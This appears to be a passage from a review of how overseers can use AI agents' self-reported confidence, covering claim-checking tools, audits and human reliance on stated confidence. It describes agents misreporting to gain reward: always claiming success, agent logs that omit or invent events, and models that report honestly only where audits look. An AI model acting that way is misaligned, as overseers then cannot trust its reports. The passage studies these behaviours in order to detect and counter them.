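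Review can make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers of different skill for a system that was 92.7% accurate alone. Sending its doubtful cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered accuracy to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Review also cost slightly more than the errors it prevented when missed cases had a low cost, but it cut the total cost by 78% when a miss cost 20 times as much.

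**Choosing what to check first** requires only a useful ranking. Agents' stated confidence can provide one even before recalibration, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). In the second sorting example, 84% of the held-back work is bad, so an overseer who inspects 20 of those pieces finds about 17 failures, compared with 14 in a random sample of all the work. If 80% of all the work were good, the same report would help the overseer find about seven failures instead of four. A weak report is relatively more helpful when failures are rare, but 45% of the failures are still in the work that looked good.

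**Stopping when the agent admits failure** is fairly safe, since false admissions have been rare so far and usually lead to nothing worse than a second attempt. But agents seldom admit failure, so an overseer should not treat the lack of an admission as a sign of success. Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent could explicitly declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that only 18% of failed coding runs ended soon after the agent had made an error it could not recover from.

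### Checking claims against the record

An agent's self-assessment can usefully direct a reviewer to specific claims even when the agent is unreliable, as long as those claims refer to events someone can look up. A report that "everything works" gives the reviewer no specific event to check. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the reviewer can find the test run, see whether it came after the last edit, and read what it covered.

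*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its messages, commands and outputs. A model then groups these records and links each claim the agent makes to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one session, an agent added a route-finding function to a Python library and reported a single passing test run. The record showed that the first tests covered only ordinary routes, and that the agent later added handling for missing points and a separate test for it. A reviewer could therefore see which check supported which part of the claim.

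The copied records are reliable, but the links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong, so the tool keeps the original records visible. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions and don't measure whether it helps reviewers catch more faults.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) leaves less to interpretation by requiring every claim to cite a place in the record. A claim about the order of two events must cite both. A program rejects claims with missing references before anyone considers their content. The program also checks exact facts, while a model judges claims that need interpretation. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) lists distinctions that a checker must preserve, such as the difference between planning a step and carrying it out, or between claiming to have verified something and verifying it.

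Checks that start from the agent's claims can't find what the agent left out, so an overseer also has to start from the record and look for what the report omits. Who writes the record also matters. *Hearsay* (2026) adds a second log, written by a process that the agent's software doesn't control. Automatically comparing the two logs in both directions exposes events the agent's own record omits or invents. Simply giving an examiner the second log achieved little. The share of one examiner's evidence that the log corroborated rose by 5.3 percentage points in one set of runs and fell by 1.4 in another. Most of what examiners cited from the log was the agent's own words, and a log entry proves only that the agent wrote them.

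Reading full logs takes a lot of work, and a summary can replace some of it. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a small model judged whether an agent had followed a set of rules. On all eight sets of rules, it was at least as accurate when it read a summary of each run as when it reread the whole record. The summaries failed when they left out evidence needed to check a rule, such as long file contents, so an overseer still has to keep the full logs.

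### How people respond to stated confidence

People generally overestimate how often models are right, but clear signs of doubt can correct them. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answers to 40 exam questions were correct. They were too trusting when they read the model's ordinary explanations. The researchers then added phrases that matched the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with these phrases, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also trusted longer explanations more, although answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be correct.

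That benefit depended on the researchers choosing informative phrases. People would presumably follow an agent's unfounded "I am sure" just as readily. Mild doubt also doesn't always make them more cautious, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that people trust a model more when it expresses medium uncertainty.

When people have to act, stated confidence seems to matter less. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), it did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) trusted the AI too little. They were told it had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Explanations then made them more confident but not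 more accurate. The surer they had been of their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one.

A visible failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed openly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers are least alert after a run of good work, and a warning helps most when it comes with the work it concerns.

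The reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. On average, they rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than by asking how sure they are.

### Do models act sensibly on their own uncertainty?

An overseer would have less to do if models declined the tasks they were likely to get wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by offering one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is at least

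$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 points, a model should decline unless it is at least 91% sure. The models almost never declined, even at a penalty of 100 points, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made hardly any difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard question set, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-nano's average, for example, went from −0.69 to just below zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But no model's average rose above zero, the score for declining every question. Most of the benefit probably came from answering less often, not from choosing well which questions to answer.

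Other experiments found more sensible behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence in their answers to 1,000 questions, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. The models declined more often when their confidence had been low. When the researchers raised one model's confidence by altering the activations that represent it, that model declined less often. The models also adjusted when told to decline below a stated level of confidence. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, told three models that one of two possible answers carried a high risk, and in most cases the models became more reluctant to give that answer.

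Models may be able to follow a rule for using their confidence without being able to derive one, which would reconcile these findings. Kumaran and colleagues either advised the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" or gave them the threshold, while Wang and colleagues mostly left them to work out the threshold from the penalty. The two studies also used different questions and models, so this is only a possible explanation.

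Even a model that follows a sensible rule will decide badly if its confidence is too high. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models chose which coding contracts to accept roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but they accepted too many because those estimates were inflated. An overseer who has recalibrated a model's confidence therefore does better to set the threshold for accepting a task and apply it to the corrected estimates, rather than let the model decide.

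### Random audits and model updates

To know $t$ and $f$, an overseer has to find out how some of the work actually turned out. Random audits can do this if they sample both the accepted work and the held-back work. An overseer who checks only the pieces the model doubted can't estimate how many of the pieces it was confident about are bad. The audits also need a stronger check than ordinary review, such as hidden tests or tasks with planted faults, because reviewers miss many silent defects.

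Small audits give rough estimates. If 42% of accepted work is good, a random sample of 100 pieces will usually give a figure between 32% and 52%, a range too wide to reliably distinguish 42% from 34%. Confirming that accepted work is very good takes a smaller sample. A random sample of 60 with no failures is fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

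Chatrath and colleagues guard against lucky results by choosing the confidence threshold on half of the cases and testing it, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualifies only if the lower end of its estimated reliability range meets the target. An overseer who changes only the target or the assumed cost of review can recalculate from the existing records, but has to run the cases again for a new model, new tools or a new kind of task.

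Kumar and colleagues' two agents show why this is needed after an update. An overseer who had learned how much to trust the weaker agent's claims, and then trusted the stronger agent's claims equally, would have greatly overestimated how informative the stronger agent's claims were. Changes in the tasks cause a similar problem. Given the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found, a correction fitted to easy tasks will leave confidence too high on hard ones.

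### When the report affects the reward

A self-assessment becomes less useful when the agent gains from a favourable one. If every accepted claim of success earns the same reward, true or not, the agent does best by always claiming success. Then $t$ and $f$ are both 1, and the share of accepted work that is good falls to the base rate.

Audits can restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose an agent knows that its work is bad. An accepted claim of success earns 1, an audit that catches a false claim costs $L$, and an admission earns $r$. If audits catch a share $q$ of false claims, admitting failure pays better when

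$$q > \frac{1-r}{1+L}$$

Audits have to catch more than 20% of false claims if admissions earn no reward and the penalty is 4. If auditors miss as many faults as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, the overseer has to audit just over half of the work to catch that many. Rewarding admissions lowers the required catch rate, but too large a reward encourages the agent to give up on tasks it could have done.

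A model can be pushed towards favourable reports without knowing that its work is bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research in which human raters often preferred confident-sounding answers whether or not they were correct, and models trained to predict such ratings favoured certainty over accuracy. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* suggests a different cause for coding agents. Their training gives plenty of feedback on whether code runs but very little on whether it serves its purpose, so they may learn to treat a task as finished once the code runs.

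Overseers can create the same pressure by choosing between agents. In Zeng and colleagues' long software projects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in far more of its failed steps than most models did. A buyer who compared agents by how often they reported problems would have counted that against it. Comparing agents by audited results avoids this, as long as the overseer keeps some audits out of training. Otherwise the agent may learn to report accurately only on the kinds of work that auditors usually check.
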